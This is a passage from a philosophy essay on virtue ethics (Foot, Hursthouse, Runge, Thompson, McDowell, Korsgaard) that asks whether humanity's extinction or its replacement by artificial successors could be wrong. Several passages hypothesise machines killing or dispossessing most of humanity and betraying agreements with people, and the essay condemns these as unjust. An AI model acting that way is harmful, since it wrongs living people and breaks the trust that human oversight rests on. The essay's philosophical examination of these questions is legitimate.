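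But a rule that excludes some traits doesn't tell anyone what to do. Runge also says that the living generation may have to make demanding efforts against dangers that only distant generations will face, so he needs to say who must make them. He compares a society to a beehive, which must produce bees that will sting in its defence. A hive can do this without every bee stinging, and a society can presumably look after its future without everyone working on it. Where the nurse, the carer and the engineers each had a good reason to remain childless, Runge can say that their society was dysfunctional. Hursthouse couldn't say that, but it doesn't give the nurse a reason to change her plans.

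One could instead attribute the failure to the group itself. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* raises the possibility that whole civilizations can have virtues, and describes collective virtue as a recent and somewhat contested idea. Runge's complaint would apply naturally to a civilization that lacked foresight. But Foot places moral goodness in the will, and a civilization doesn't have a will in the way a person does. People would still have to decide who should act for it, and those people would then have the duty for ordinary reasons, such as their office or abilities.

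### Caring about descendants for one's own sake

Runge writes that not undermining the ability of future generations to survive is relevant to us as a condition of living virtuously and achieving eudaimonia. This sounds selfish. A man who protected a forest so that he could count as a good human being, rather than so that people would have a forest, would be acting for the wrong reason.

Runge can answer, as Hursthouse could about compassion, that what makes a trait a virtue need not be what the virtuous person thinks about. He also says that people should value virtues such as empathy for their own sake. Oddly, though, his argument leaves out what such a person has in mind when she thinks of people ten thousand years from now. She might simply want them to have good lives, but then her reason is benevolence, and the sustainability requirement only confirms that her benevolence has the right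 scope.

A Neo-Aristotelian could instead appeal to Johann Frick's argument that humanity may have value in itself that is worth preserving. A comment in *Non-consequentialist longtermism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to this argument. This makes humanity the object of concern, rather than the character of the people who preserve it, which is probably closer to what most people feel. But a Neo-Aristotelian would have to explain "value in itself" without bringing back plain goodness. People value particular things, such as a language or an old forest, without ranking worlds, so the explanation may be possible, but Runge's argument doesn't provide it.

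### An extinction without greed

Suppose a whole society accepts Shiller's argument. Its people build happy successors, leave them the Earth, and have no more children. They act out of generosity and make some sacrifices, and nobody forces anyone. Their choice involves none of the greed or gluttony in Runge's example.

His remarks on empathy suggest how he would respond. If being empathetic meant caring only about one's contemporaries, and we knew that this would lead to extinction, then empathy in that sense would not be a virtue. He compares such an interpretation of a virtue to bad grammar. By the same reasoning, people who knowingly end the species through their generosity are not truly generous. But this verdict follows from the requirement alone, without considering how these people behave. We normally judge character by how people treat others, what they notice and what they are willing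 to give up, and these people do well in all of that. A successionist can say that it is more certain that they are generous than that the requirement is correct.

Runge could reply that they reason badly, because they treat happiness as a quantity that somebody ought to increase, whoever has it. This reply is better, but it relies on his rejection of plain goodness and his claim that good reasoning for a human being is specifically human. The requirement that a life form be able to last adds little to it. The reply would also not apply to people who stopped having children because they expected the children to suffer terribly. If those children could still have lived virtuous lives, Runge's standard seems to favour having them, but many people would hesitate to call someone vicious for deciding not to.

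Justice raises a similar problem. Dishonesty is a virtue on Mars because the Martians need it to survive. If human beings could survive only by enslaving some people, would a willingness to enslave be a virtue here? Runge need not say so, because lasting is necessary but not sufficient for a valid description. He could call the situation an accident, outside the normal conditions by which we judge character, so that just people who refused would still be good human beings. But he already counts a unique asteroid among the normal dangers for human beings, which makes it harder to treat a choice between slavery and extinction as an accident.

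### Who counts as a descendant

Runge gives priority to the descendants of the human species, which leaves some room for change. He treats a life form as belonging to a species at a particular point in its evolution, and wrens that took to the air would still have been wrens. On his view, people in the distant future could presumably differ a good deal from us without humanity having died out. He sets no limit on how much they could differ.

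Hanson would include advanced AIs, since he thinks they are literally our descendants. Runge's argument doesn't support this, because the requirement concerns how a species reproduces, and he holds that nobody can adopt the standards of another kind of being just by identifying with it. In the abstract of another article, listed on PhilPeople, Runge discusses robots that run emulations of a whole human brain. He proposes that naturalistic virtue ethics gives more reason than utilitarian or deontological views to doubt that such robots have a human-like moral status. A being could have high moral status without belonging to our species or continuing humanity. Still, if Runge doubts that a copy of a human brain has a human-like status, he is unlikely to accept a language model as an heir.

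A successionist could satisfy Runge more easily by keeping some human beings. Suppose artificial successors run almost everything and outnumber us a million to one, but a few thousand people live on in a protected valley and raise children. Runge doesn't ask for many people or for easy lives, so this could be enough if they could last and still take responsibility for how they lived. If the successors fed them and made every important decision, they would be more like Lott's wolves in the zoo, and it is doubtful that their lives would meet even a minimal standard.

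## The view that natural goodness is silent about extinction

Runge and Hursthouse both think that the standard for judging human beings counts against letting humanity end. A simpler reading of Foot, which we can call the silent reading, has no such consequence. On this reading, a life form is a standard for judging the individuals that have it, and the standard doesn't imply that there ought to be any such individuals.

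### A flawless dodo

The dodo, a flightless bird that lived only on Mauritius, died out in the seventeenth century after sailors brought animals that probably ate its eggs. Suppose that one of the last dodos had strong legs, found plenty of fruit and sat on its egg as dodos do. It was a perfectly good dodo, and its bad luck in outliving the rest of its kind didn't make it defective.

Foot's own account supports this reading, because she does not count species among the things that can have natural goodness. People may have reasons to wish that the dodo had survived, such as its place in an ecosystem or its use as food, but those reasons do not come from the standard for judging individual dodos.

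The standard covers reproduction, since a dodo that abandoned its egg would have been defective. But it applies only to what each bird does. If every dodo sat on its egg and rats ate all the eggs, the species would die out although no dodo was defective. For human beings even this requirement is weaker, since Foot thinks a person may choose to have no children.

Runge would probably treat the dodo like the wren after the cats settled, as a bird whose old standard had lapsed, although his exemption for species that cannot adapt might well restore the verdict. But even if the standard had lapsed, his requirement only determines which descriptions of dodo life can serve as a standard. It doesn't imply that there ought to be dodos. Similarly, a bread recipe is bad if it always produces something inedible, but a good recipe doesn't imply that anyone ought to bake.

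### Reasons and greenhouses

James Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, asks the more radical question of why the flourishing of any kind of thing should matter to anyone. He is sympathetic to expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval rather than describe facts. Foot thought that plants were a problem for expressivists, because a tree's roots are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude to the tree.

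Lenman discusses the kudzu vine, an invasive plant that Judith Jarvis Thomson had used as an example. Nobody in their right mind wants a healthy kudzu vine, and anyone who wants one at all wants a stunted one that will do little damage. Yet it seems natural to call the healthy vine a good specimen, which suggests that "good" here has nothing to do with what people want. Lenman thinks this doesn't follow. People usually want living things to be healthy, so they get used to calling healthy things good, and they keep doing so even when they don't want the thing to be healthy. He imagines a community that calls every coin a "blessing" because receiving a coin is normally a blessing. People there use the word even for a special coin that signals that somebody intends to murder the recipient, but their usage doesn't show that receiving it is fortunate.

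Lenman's smallpox example matters more for extinction. A strain of smallpox can thrive, but in his view a good smallpox virus is usually a dead one. Health workers had wiped out the disease by 1980, and few people think they overlooked a reason for keeping it. Viruses may not be alive, but the example works equally well with the malaria parasite, which certainly is. If a life form's standard of goodness implied that the form ought to exist, there would be some reason to keep the malaria parasite for its own sake, and most people don't believe there is.

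Lenman also doubts that natural defects are real faults. Hursthouse accepts that a male cheetah is not defective if he leaves his pregnant mate to hunt for herself. Lenman imagines a male who considerately hunts for her. Lenman is willing to call this male defective if the word only means that he is untypical of his species in certain ways, but not if it means that something is really wrong with him. A greenhouse, Lenman says, contains healthier and less healthy plants, but "except when you are inside it, there are no reasons in your greenhouse".

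A follower of Foot can accept the remark about the greenhouse, because on Foot's account only beings who can recognise reasons have reasons. So the view that natural goodness is silent about extinction doesn't depend on Lenman's expressivism. One can hold that cruelty is a real defect in a human being and still deny that the human life form has any claim to exist.

### The strongest reply

A follower of Hursthouse can concede almost all of this. The standard for a good shepherd doesn't imply that there ought to be sheep, yet a shepherd who lets his flock die through neglect is a bad shepherd. Similarly, the standard for a good human being may not imply that there ought to be human beings, but people who don't care whether any come after them may still be bad human beings. This reply depends only on the claim that concern for the future of the species is part of living well as a human being,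 not on any claim about the value of the species.

This also explains why people can eradicate the malaria parasite without any defect, since concern for its future is no part of a good human life. The reply doesn't give biology any authority over people either. McDowell and Hursthouse think people must examine their lives from a certain outlook, and that outlook already includes love for their children.

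The reply succeeds against the argument from the dodo, which shows only that a species can die out without its members being at fault. People, unlike dodos, can understand what is happening to their species. But a shepherd has taken charge of a flock, and it is less clear that each human being is in charge of the species. Someone who thinks natural goodness is silent about extinction can agree that good parents care about their children and grandchildren, but still ask why this concern should extend to people a thousand generations away.

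Lenman would probably raise a different objection. He describes a gangster, Al, who doesn't give a damn about his responsibilities to others. We may insist that our reasons apply to Al anyway, but Lenman doesn't think Foot and her followers have explained what this could mean if those reasons don't connect with anything Al cares about. The same objection might apply to Ines, the engineer who doesn't care whether anyone lives after the present generation. But if it works, it also works against telling Al that murder is wrong, so it gives no special support to indifference about extinction. The better reason to hesitate over Ines is that most of us are much surer that Al is at fault than that she is.

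### Killing people and ending a lineage

The succession claim tends to conflate killing or dispossessing the people now alive with ending the human line. Either can happen without the other. An army of machines that killed nine people in ten and left the rest alone would commit an enormous crime, but the human line would continue. If a population freely stopped having children, the line would end without anyone being killed.

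We can judge the killing unjust and uncharitable without ranking worlds. Killing people or taking what they need to live violates their rights, which on Foot's account rest on human needs. A charitable person doesn't want people to lose their lives or to become dependants in a world that others own. This is true even if the killers have a better use for the land, and the victims don't have to show that they would have used it well.

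Ranking outcomes can obscure the wrong. Many philosophers find it plausible that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, calls this the Intuition of Neutrality and discusses John Broome's objection that such neutrality is "greedy". If we combine a harm with enough neutral additions, the whole change may count as no worse than what we had before. Suppose a takeover killed a billion people and created a trillion happy digital minds. On a greedy ranking, we might be unable to say that the result was worse. Someone who condemns the takeover as unjust doesn't have this problem, because creating the minds does nothing to make up for wronging the people.

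Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about human extinction into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the way it happens is. Further-loss views hold that the end of humanity's existence is an additional loss, and pro-extinctionist views hold that our extinction would be better. The silent reading by itself is close to an equivalence view, although its defenders would talk about wrongs and misfortunes rather than how bad extinction is. But it denies only that the additional loss follows from the human standard, so someone who accepts it can still look for other reasons to want humanity to continue.

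### Others who come after us

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if humanity does not go extinct, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and early. The main difference seems to be that other people will survive them. Why should that be so important?

One answer comes from Samuel Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012), the text of his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after we die. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* describes his two thought experiments. In the first, you live as long as you otherwise would, but the Earth is completely destroyed thirty days after your death. In the second, an infertility scenario taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has to die early, but no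 more children are born and everyone knows that human life will soon disappear.

Scheffler conjectures that in these circumstances people would stop valuing much of what they now value. Medical research would obviously suffer, because a cure that takes fifty years to find would have no patients. People would also have less reason to reform institutions or protect the environment. More provocatively, he suggests that they might lose interest in music, literature and history, and even in food and sex, as the people in James's novel do. A course handout on Scheffler from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes James's description of their lassitude, depression and perpetual headaches. Scheffler also thinks that people who take part in a tradition see themselves as custodians of something for later generations, which they couldn't do if there were none.

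Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes Scheffler's conclusion that in one specific sense the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own. He doesn't deny that people are terrified of dying. But although everyone knows they will die, most people still manage to care about their work and their friends, and he thinks they would find this much harder if humanity were about to end.

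Scheffler's argument starts from what living people already care about, so it gives them a reason to want humanity to continue without ranking worlds or appealing to a standard for the species. But its prediction about how people would react to human extinction rests mainly on imagination and a novel. Some people would surely despair, while others might find that their friends and gardens mattered to them as much as ever. Michael Cholbi criticises Scheffler for tying the hope that humanity continues too closely to particular ways of valuing, such as the wish to conserve things or to have a personal relation to the future. He argues that people who value only experiences or consequences, and take an impersonal view of the future, would have at least as much reason for this hope. If he is right, the hope is more widely shared than Scheffler's argument suggests, but an impersonal version of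 it may again involve ranking worlds.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, reaches a similar position while denying that, from an impersonal point of view, it matters when humanity ends. Some generation will be the last, however long we postpone the end. He thinks the concern to have successors is reasonable because it is personal and local. People want others to come after them who will think about them and their work, much as they want children in order to leave behind something they value. So each generation has a reason not to be the last. This reason is weaker than Runge's requirement, but it deals better with the prospect of great suffering, which Lenman thinks can outweigh the wish for successors. He also thinks people can take that wish too far, by having children however badly those children's lives are likely to go.

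Neither argument clearly requires the successors to be human. An author who wants readers might be satisfied with artificial ones who understood her books. Cancer research would be pointless among beings who couldn't get cancer, but pure mathematics wouldn't be. The comfort people could take from artificial successors would depend on whether the successors really cared about the same things or only stored a record of them. Scheffler's argument is therefore strong against an empty future but weaker against one that contains the right sort of machines.

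### Keeping what is valuable

Frick's argument is better suited to the question of replacement. He compares two answers to why we should ensure humanity's long-term survival. The first is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives, which is close to Shiller's view and could favour any happy beings. The second, which Frick develops, is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. On this view, the appropriate response is to try to sustain it.

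A person who loves an old cathedral can agree that architects could put up a finer building on the site and still refuse to have it demolished, without being irrational. Mogensen says that people can properly value humanity in this way according to Frick and G. A. Cohen, who defended the conservation of existing things of value. Someone who wants to conserve humanity can grant Faggella that the successors would be more capable and happier than we are, but deny that this is a reason to let them replace us.

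Humanity can have final value in the sense that people have reason to value it for its own sake, even if it is not good in an absolute sense. They may have this reason as human beings, even if a digital mind or a Martian does not. The drawback is that the reason would then not apply to a successor. It would still apply to the people deciding whether to build one, and they are the people a Neo-Aristotelian wants to advise.

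It is harder to say what we would be conserving, and Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity consists in. According to the article *‘Humanity’*, most people, when pressed, do not think that humanity is simply all the living humans, and it seems more like a corporate entity that is independent of its members. A university, for example, can survive the replacement of every student and teacher. If humanity were like this, a successionist could say that artificial members might gradually join it until no human members remained. People who love humanity could reasonably answer that they love human beings and their way of living, not an institution that human beings happen to have founded.

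In a paper that Queen's University has announced, Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. He notes that utilitarianism cannot explain why it matters terribly to preserve a utopian future but not a dystopian one, since a large enough dystopia may contain more happiness. This is a good objection to simply counting happy lives. But if humanity were valuable only for its rational activity, artificial successors who reasoned well could supply that value, so this proposal would protect humanity less than Frick's does.

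Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes Frick's view as one of several on which humanity has value beyond the welfare of future lives. A sceptic will ask how much weight this additional value has. Few people would want to force anyone to have children to preserve it. Humanity, like a cathedral, can presumably be worth keeping without being worth every sacrifice.

### Four cases

In a violent takeover, machines or the people who control them kill or dispossess most of humanity, and the rest die out. In a covert mass sterilisation, somebody makes everyone infertile but otherwise treats them well, and the successors inherit the Earth when the last person dies. In the third case, everybody freely chooses to have no children and to leave the world to artificial successors. In the fourth, a catastrophe that nobody can prevent will kill everyone in two hundred years, and people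 build successors that can survive it.

| Case | Silent reading | Hursthouse's criterion | Runge's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover | Wrong, because it is unjust and cruel to living people | Those who bring it about show vices such as cruelty, and their disregard for the species fails the test too | Ruled out, because no way of life that includes this could last |
| Covert mass sterilisation | Wrong, because it deceives living people and injures them | Those who do it show dishonesty and injustice, and their disregard for the species fails the test too | Ruled out, although nobody dies early |
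| Voluntary childlessness with artificial successors | No fault in ending the line as such | Depends on motives: general indifference to the species fails, but people may each have good reasons | Ruled out, however kindly everyone behaves |
| Successors only because extinction is unavoidable | No fault | No fault, since the project need not express indifference | No fault, because the living cannot help later generations to survive |

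The three views agree about the first two cases, but for partly different reasons. Sterilisation is the more interesting case because it directly affects only living people, who may never notice. Foot counts an inability to reproduce as a defect in a human being, so the perpetrators have damaged everyone's bodies without asking. They have also put people into Scheffler's infertility scenario. If he is right about what that would do to them, ending the human line itself injures the living, and justice can condemn it for that reason.

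The silent reading is consistent with Runge's condemnation of people who kill a distant generation or knowingly leave it no chance to survive, because in both cases there will be people to wrong. It conflicts with his view of voluntary childlessness, because in that case there will be no one to wrong.

But past generations might have a complaint. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears, who gave up lives and livelihoods for the good of posterity, by making their sacrifices less morally worthwhile. Someone who thinks natural goodness is silent about extinction can still accept this complaint, because it is about justice. It is strongest where people made sacrifices for distant generations, but many soldiers and parents were probably thinking of their own grandchildren, who have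 already benefited.

The third case also depends heavily on unanimity. In any real population some people would want children, and others would have spent their lives on things that need a next generation. A majority that pressed them to go along, or made it impossible to raise a child in a world run for machines, would treat them unjustly. The silent reading excuses only a choice that everybody really makes, which is much less than most successionists want.

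The verdict on the fourth case holds only if extinction really is unavoidable. That condition isn't met when a company builds successors because it believes a competitor would otherwise destroy humanity, since the company and its competitors could all stop. If astronomers had found a threat that nobody could stop, people might reasonably want successors for the reason Lenman gives, so that someone would remember them and their work.

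## The view that virtues belong to the human form of life

Suppose that people freely left the world to artificial successors who kept every promise, told the truth and never killed anyone. On Thompson's reading of natural goodness, and probably on Foot's, it would be a mistake to say that better people had replaced worse ones. If justice is good in human beings in the way that night vision is good in owls, a being of another kind could do everything a just person does without having our virtue, and could fail to do it without having our vice.

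### Reasoning well as a human being

The claim is easiest to accept for a virtue like temperance. Foot remarked to Voorhoeve that animals with a taste for alcohol would probably drink themselves to death if they had enough of it, whereas people can see what drink does to them and control the urge. Temperance makes sense only in a creature that has such appetites and can restrain them.

It is harder to believe this of practical reason, the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. One might expect the virtues to vary with a creature's appetites while reason stayed the same for everyone. In *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), the essay about the farm boy who refused to join the SS, Foot rejects theories that explain what is rational for any agent at all by its present desires or by its own good on the whole. A defender of self-interest might say that remorse would have ruined the boy's life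 in the SS, but Foot thinks this is special pleading. Her own view is that goodness sets "a necessary condition of practical rationality", a phrase from *Natural Goodness* quoted in *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* (2002).

A follower of Kant could accept this and add that justice is rational for every being that can reason. Foot differs from Kant in explaining why reasoning well includes justice. She asked Voorhoeve about a young smoker who says he doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. Most people think he is silly, which suggests that prudence is part of rationality even for someone who doesn't care about his future. Foot challenged Voorhoeve to find a basis for calling imprudence a defect that would not also make injustice one. Her own basis is that human life requires people to choose efficient means and to recognise the reasons that matter, and that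 someone who fails at either reasons badly.

This works well against anyone who accepts prudence and rejects justice, which is a common position. It also makes the standard of good reasoning depend on what a kind of creature needs. Some of that standard may still apply to all thinkers. A Martian would surely be reasoning badly if it chose means it knew would fail, whatever Martian life was like. But which ends are worth pursuing, and whether a promise counts as a reason, could well vary between species.

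### Creatures that are born helpless and die

A newborn human can't feed itself or keep warm, and depends on other people for years. Most people will need such help again when they are ill or old. A species like this needs members who will look after those who can't repay them. A species whose members hatched fully grown and never fell ill would not have this need, so if one of them felt nothing for a struggling neighbour, we couldn't assume that something was wrong with it.

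Death and injury make courage necessary in a similar way. Foot told Voorhoeve that all human beings need courage to face danger, challenges and loss. They need it for more than keeping themselves alive, because people with much to lose must still protect children and stand up to bullies. A creature that could not be hurt or lose what it cared about would have no need for courage.

People need the practice of promising, as Anscombe described it, only because they are separate and can't see one another's intentions. A colony whose members shared every thought and always wanted the same thing would have no use for promises. It would be odd to praise them for their good faith, or to pity them for lacking it.

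Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, notes that Foot counts a human being who can't learn language or work with others as defective. Levy calls her next step, to moral virtue, more controversial, partly because a need for justice seems to show only that justice is useful to people. Foot would answer that "useful" is too weak, because friendship and family life as we know them require people who can trust one another, so justice is part of the life whose goodness we are judging.

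Human needs also change, which did not trouble Foot. She said that different standards might apply where people had altered their surroundings, but she thought that people everywhere needed courage, temperance and wisdom.

### Lions, Martians and Saturnians

When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs that other males have fathered, which lets the lionesses breed again sooner. Suppose that lions could talk and reason but otherwise lived as they do now. Killing antelope could hardly be a vice in them, since lions can't live on grass. Killing the cubs is a harder case. If it belongs to the life of the lion, a male who spared them out of pity would seem to be a worse lion for doing so.

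Foot need not accept this right away. She thinks reason makes human good different from animal good, and it might change what is good for lions too. Rational lions might come to see killing cubs as a horror they ought to give up. But she has no standard above both lions and people that would require them to see it that way. Whether they should would depend on what a good life is for a rational lion, and we don't know what that is.

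Thompson accepts this consequence in *Apprehending Human Form* (2004). In Plato's dialogues, Thrasymachus and Callicles argue that justice is mere convention and that taking it seriously is a vice. Anscombe, Foot and Hursthouse reply that the unjust person is defective. Thompson agrees with them about human beings, but he thinks they should admit that Thrasymachus and Callicles might be exactly right about Martians. His Martians think in concepts and make objective judgements, as we do, but considerations of justice might play no part in their lives. He says we have no more idea what would count as a reason for action among them than what would count as good eyesight. He calls this position "immoralism about the Martians".

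Thompson thinks this divides the view from both Hume's and Kant's followers, who claim to know principles of good reasoning that would hold for people and Martians alike. In his view, the human standard wouldn't even cover "twin humans", creatures exactly like us who evolved separately on another planet. He compares life forms to languages, and says that the twins' language would be a different one from ours even if it matched ours in every respect. Excluding the twins seems extreme, because it is hard to see what they could lack that would make their justice a different virtue.

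In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson separates Foot's theory into three layers, each depending on the one before, because he thinks her critics tend to confuse them. The most abstract layer concerns the logic of judging living things by their form. A Martian philosopher could accept it without change, and so could Callicles, who thinks conventional morality deforms people. Disagreement begins when someone says which traits are virtues in a given kind of creature.

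Kant provides the best contrast, because he held that the moral law applies to every rational being. In a 1755 book on the heavens, he supposed that the inhabitants of Saturn, being made of finer matter, would be much more intelligent than we are, and he wondered whether they might be too wise to sin. On his later moral theory, the same law would apply to them and they would find it easier to obey, so we could rank them above human beings on a single moral scale. For Thompson, an untempted Saturnian might be an excellent Saturnian, but we couldn't say that it had succeeded where we fail. People who hope for wise and unselfish artificial successors often seem to imagine them as Kant imagined the Saturnians, and they need something like his single scale.

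Friendship shows why a human standard might be worth having. Aristotle thought that nobody can have many close friends, because friends spend their lives together. Giving one second to each of eight billion people would take more than 250 years. A person who tried to befriend everyone would end up with no friends, so this can't be an ideal for humans, though people can wish everyone well and treat strangers fairly. A Saturnian that could attend to billions of others at once might be cold if it settled for three friends. But if we judged people by what would be good in such a being, even the most devoted human friend would count as a failure at friendship. It makes more sense to say that befriending everyone is an ideal for beings like that Saturnian and not for us.

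### Knowing one's own form from within

Thompson argues that even if the human form determines what virtue is, we don't have to ask biologists how to live, because people don't learn about their own form only by observing members of the species.

He begins with a diver who finds an unknown jellyfish and takes it for a deformed specimen of a familiar species. When she sees that the reef is full of them, she realises that they are a new kind, with its own standard for what counts as deformed. She learns everything about the new kind by observation, much as dentists learn about human teeth. A person in pain, by contrast, knows that he is in pain without observing himself. Pain also differs from an individual peculiarity such as a scar on the forehead, because it can occur only in a creature whose form of life includes the capacity for pain, just as only someone who has learned some method of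 calculation can do long division. So a person can know something general about human beings by reflecting on his own case.

Thompson takes his other example from Anscombe's work on intention. A man gets up from the kitchen table to put his camera away upstairs. He already knows what he is doing, but an onlooker could not reliably guess it because the man has hardly moved. In the same way, a Martian with a telescope could find out by observation that human beings think and act for reasons, whereas we know it from within. Thompson says there are two forms of knowledge here, "but not two things known".

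He suggests that moral knowledge could be like this. Eckert (2025) finds the same idea in Anscombe, who argued that we can understand what it means to keep a promise without a sociological study. Lott goes further and treats moral virtue as a kind of knowledge of the human form. An oak can have good roots without any conception of the life of oaks, but a generous person has to understand something about what is good in human life, since she acts from that understanding and not from instinct. She may be unable to state it as a theory.

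This answers the charge that the view turns ethics into biology, but it doesn't show that any particular trait is a virtue. Thompson claims only to have made room for the view. We learn from pain and thought which capacities we have, but not how to use them well. A cruel man also knows from within how good revenge can feel. Thompson admits that we can judge which upbringings are good for a human being only by relying on practical judgements that our own upbringing has helped to form. So Callicles could say that he too knows the human form from within, and that Thompson is the one deformed by his upbringing.

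Whatever people know from within about good and bad action, they know as human beings. They would know artificial successors only by observing their behavior, as the Martian with the telescope knows us.

### The wolf that asks why

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), John McDowell doubts that facts about a species could determine what a reasoning creature should do. Foot had called a wolf defective if it ate with the pack but did not join the hunt. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It can now consider actions that don't come naturally to wolves, and it may ask why it should hunt with the others if it could hang back and still get a share of the meat.

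Telling the wolf that wolves need to hunt together won't help it decide what to do. McDowell points out that the statement, like any natural-historical judgement, allows for exceptions, so it doesn't follow that this wolf needs to. We can call an individual wolf defective because the judgement allows for exceptions, but for the same reason the judgement gives that wolf no instruction. A wolf that can reflect can also treat its own instincts as one more fact to take into account. *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, a chapter in a book on Foot, describes the resulting difficulty for the naturalist. If she stresses that the norms of a species are objective, she fails to show how they guide someone who is deciding what to do.

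McDowell himself holds that upbringing gives people a second nature. Children learn to notice that someone has been left out or that a story isn't true, and in time they see such things as reasons without further argument. People can criticise what they have learned, but only by drawing on other things they have learned. Biology can't prove to them, from outside their upbringing, that they ought to be just. As *Elevating Human Being* (2017) explains, McDowell and Julia Annas still count as naturalists because this development is entirely natural. Biology also limits what upbringing can do, just as, in Aristotle's example, nobody could train a stone to move upwards by throwing it repeatedly.

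Foot would probably say that the wolf's questioning has to stop somewhere. In *Natural Goodness* she says that to ask why one should do what it is rational to do is to ask for a reason where reasons have come to an end. But the wolf is asking whether a rational wolf would hunt with the pack, not why it should be rational. Thompson can offer more here, because if knowledge of a form can come from within, a wolf that had grown up well would already see the needs of the others as a reason, without anyone having to derive this from a study of wolves. Thompson is therefore fairly close to McDowell on justification.

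They differ more over who can have the virtues. *Elevating Human Being* reports critics' objection that human nature no longer serves as a standard in McDowell's and Annas's view. If a good upbringing is what makes someone just, an AI successor might acquire our second nature without sharing our biology, since developers train AI systems partly on human judgements about how to behave. Its justice could then be the same virtue as ours.

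*Elevating Human Being* proposes to bring human nature back in by treating it as the raw material of the virtues, and compares moral education to a craft that respects its materials. On this view, a virtue has a kind of beauty, called humaneness, that only something made from human nature can have. The same training applied to a machine would produce something else, just as a design that suits oak may look wrong in steel. The view is attractive and may explain why imitation kindness makes some people uneasy, but it shows at most that a machine could not be humane in this sense. Someone could accept that and still think the machine was just.

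### Successors that behave well

Runge has an example that fits the well-behaved successors. In a film about an evil sorcerer, trained owls appear as a flock, and one cries out whenever the sorcerer comes near. A goose that warned its flock like this would be doing what a good goose does, but the owl has only learned a trick, and that doesn't make it a good owl. Likewise, a machine that always keeps its word does something that is good in a human being. This doesn't make it a good human being, and doesn't yet show that it is good as whatever it is. Breaking its word wouldn't show that it was bad of its kind either. It might not have a kind in the relevant sense, which is a separate problem.

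It follows that "our moral superiors" has no clear meaning as a description of such machines. The phrase ranks people and machines on one scale, but on this view each kind of being has its own. Thompson observes that what would be lame in a hare is sound movement in a tortoise. We can still say that the hare is faster, because speed is the same in both. Similarly, we could find out whether machines tell fewer lies than people or kill fewer people, and such comparisons would matter greatly to anyone living among the machines. But the totals alone wouldn't show that the machines are better than we are. Even among people, someone who tells fewer lies isn't always more honest, since he may have had less to hide.

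When Faggella speaks of a successor's moral value, he may mean that its life would matter, so that it would be wrong to make it suffer, rather than that it would be virtuous. The view doesn't deny this. How we should treat other beings is a question about our own justice and compassion, and Hursthouse allows that a virtuous person might even die for an alien. So someone who holds the view can care what happens to the successors and still see no sense in calling them better than us.

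A drawback of this view is that we can't call hostile machines wicked either. If machines killed most of humanity on their own initiative, we could say that their builders had acted unjustly or recklessly, and that everyone else had good reason to fight back. But on Thompson's account we couldn't say that the machines had been unjust, unless justice had a place in their own way of life. Perhaps this is acceptable for a machine that has never dealt with us except as obstacles. It is much harder to accept if the machines had made agreements with us and understood what a promise was, because the people they betrayed would surely think that the machines had wronged them.

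## The view that virtues bind every rational being

On what we can call the universal view, justice binds any being that can act for reasons, whatever its species or make-up. A human being, a Martian and an artificial successor would all have to keep their promises, and for the same reason, so people would be right to feel wronged if machines betrayed them.

### Kant's law and Korsgaard's argument

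The view comes mainly from Kant. In the preface to his 1785 book, which Orr translates as *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not only humans. He infers that the ground of the obligation can't lie in human nature or human circumstances. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals*, another translation of the same book, he asks by what right we could make something a law for every rational nature when it may be true only under the contingent conditions of humanity.

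This argument assumes that moral demands are absolutely necessary. A follower of Foot can reply that a demand is strict enough if it holds for every human being, whatever that person wants, and that the prohibition on lying need not also bind rational beings on Saturn. To answer this, a Kantian has to show that moral demands come from reason alone, not from human needs.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to show this in *The Sources of Normativity* by asking what it takes to act for reasons. A hungry dog that sees food goes for it. A person can ask whether her urge to eat is a reason to eat, and to answer she needs some conception of herself that makes certain things worth doing. A nurse gets out of bed at three in the morning because a patient has called and she is a nurse. But nobody has to be a nurse, and she can ask why being one should matter to her. Korsgaard answers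 that a reflective being can't act without reasons and can't have reasons without some such identity. The nurse needs an identity because of what Kantians call her humanity, her capacity to choose ends for reasons, which a Martian could also have. So whenever she takes a reason seriously, she is already treating that capacity as valuable. Philosophy News' *If you had no normative conception of your identity* quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".

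That concerns only one's own humanity. To extend it to other people, Korsgaard relies on the idea that reasons are general. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* quotes her claim that someone who acts on a principle he couldn't let everyone act on treats his own reason as stronger than another person's exactly similar reason. For example, a driver who jumps a queue because he is late acts as if his lateness mattered more than that of the drivers he passes.

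The step from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours is the weaker part of Korsgaard's argument. In *Ethical credentials of partiality*, Cottingham doubts a similar step by Thomas Nagel, from the fact that each of us is special from our own point of view to the claim that no one is more important than anyone else. He imagines a benevolent spectator looking down on the planet, and asks why it should be obvious to this spectator that Gerard, a neo-fascist football hooligan, matters as much as everybody else. Korsgaard can say that if I must value my humanity, then by the same argument you must value yours, but she needs a further argument to show that I must value yours. Elsewhere she argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. This seems to show that I can understand your reasons, but perhaps not that I have to act on them.

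The case for the universal view may therefore depend more on its rival's difficulties than on a proof of its own. Several critics of Foot think these difficulties push naturalists towards Kant.

### The man who thought he was a dragon

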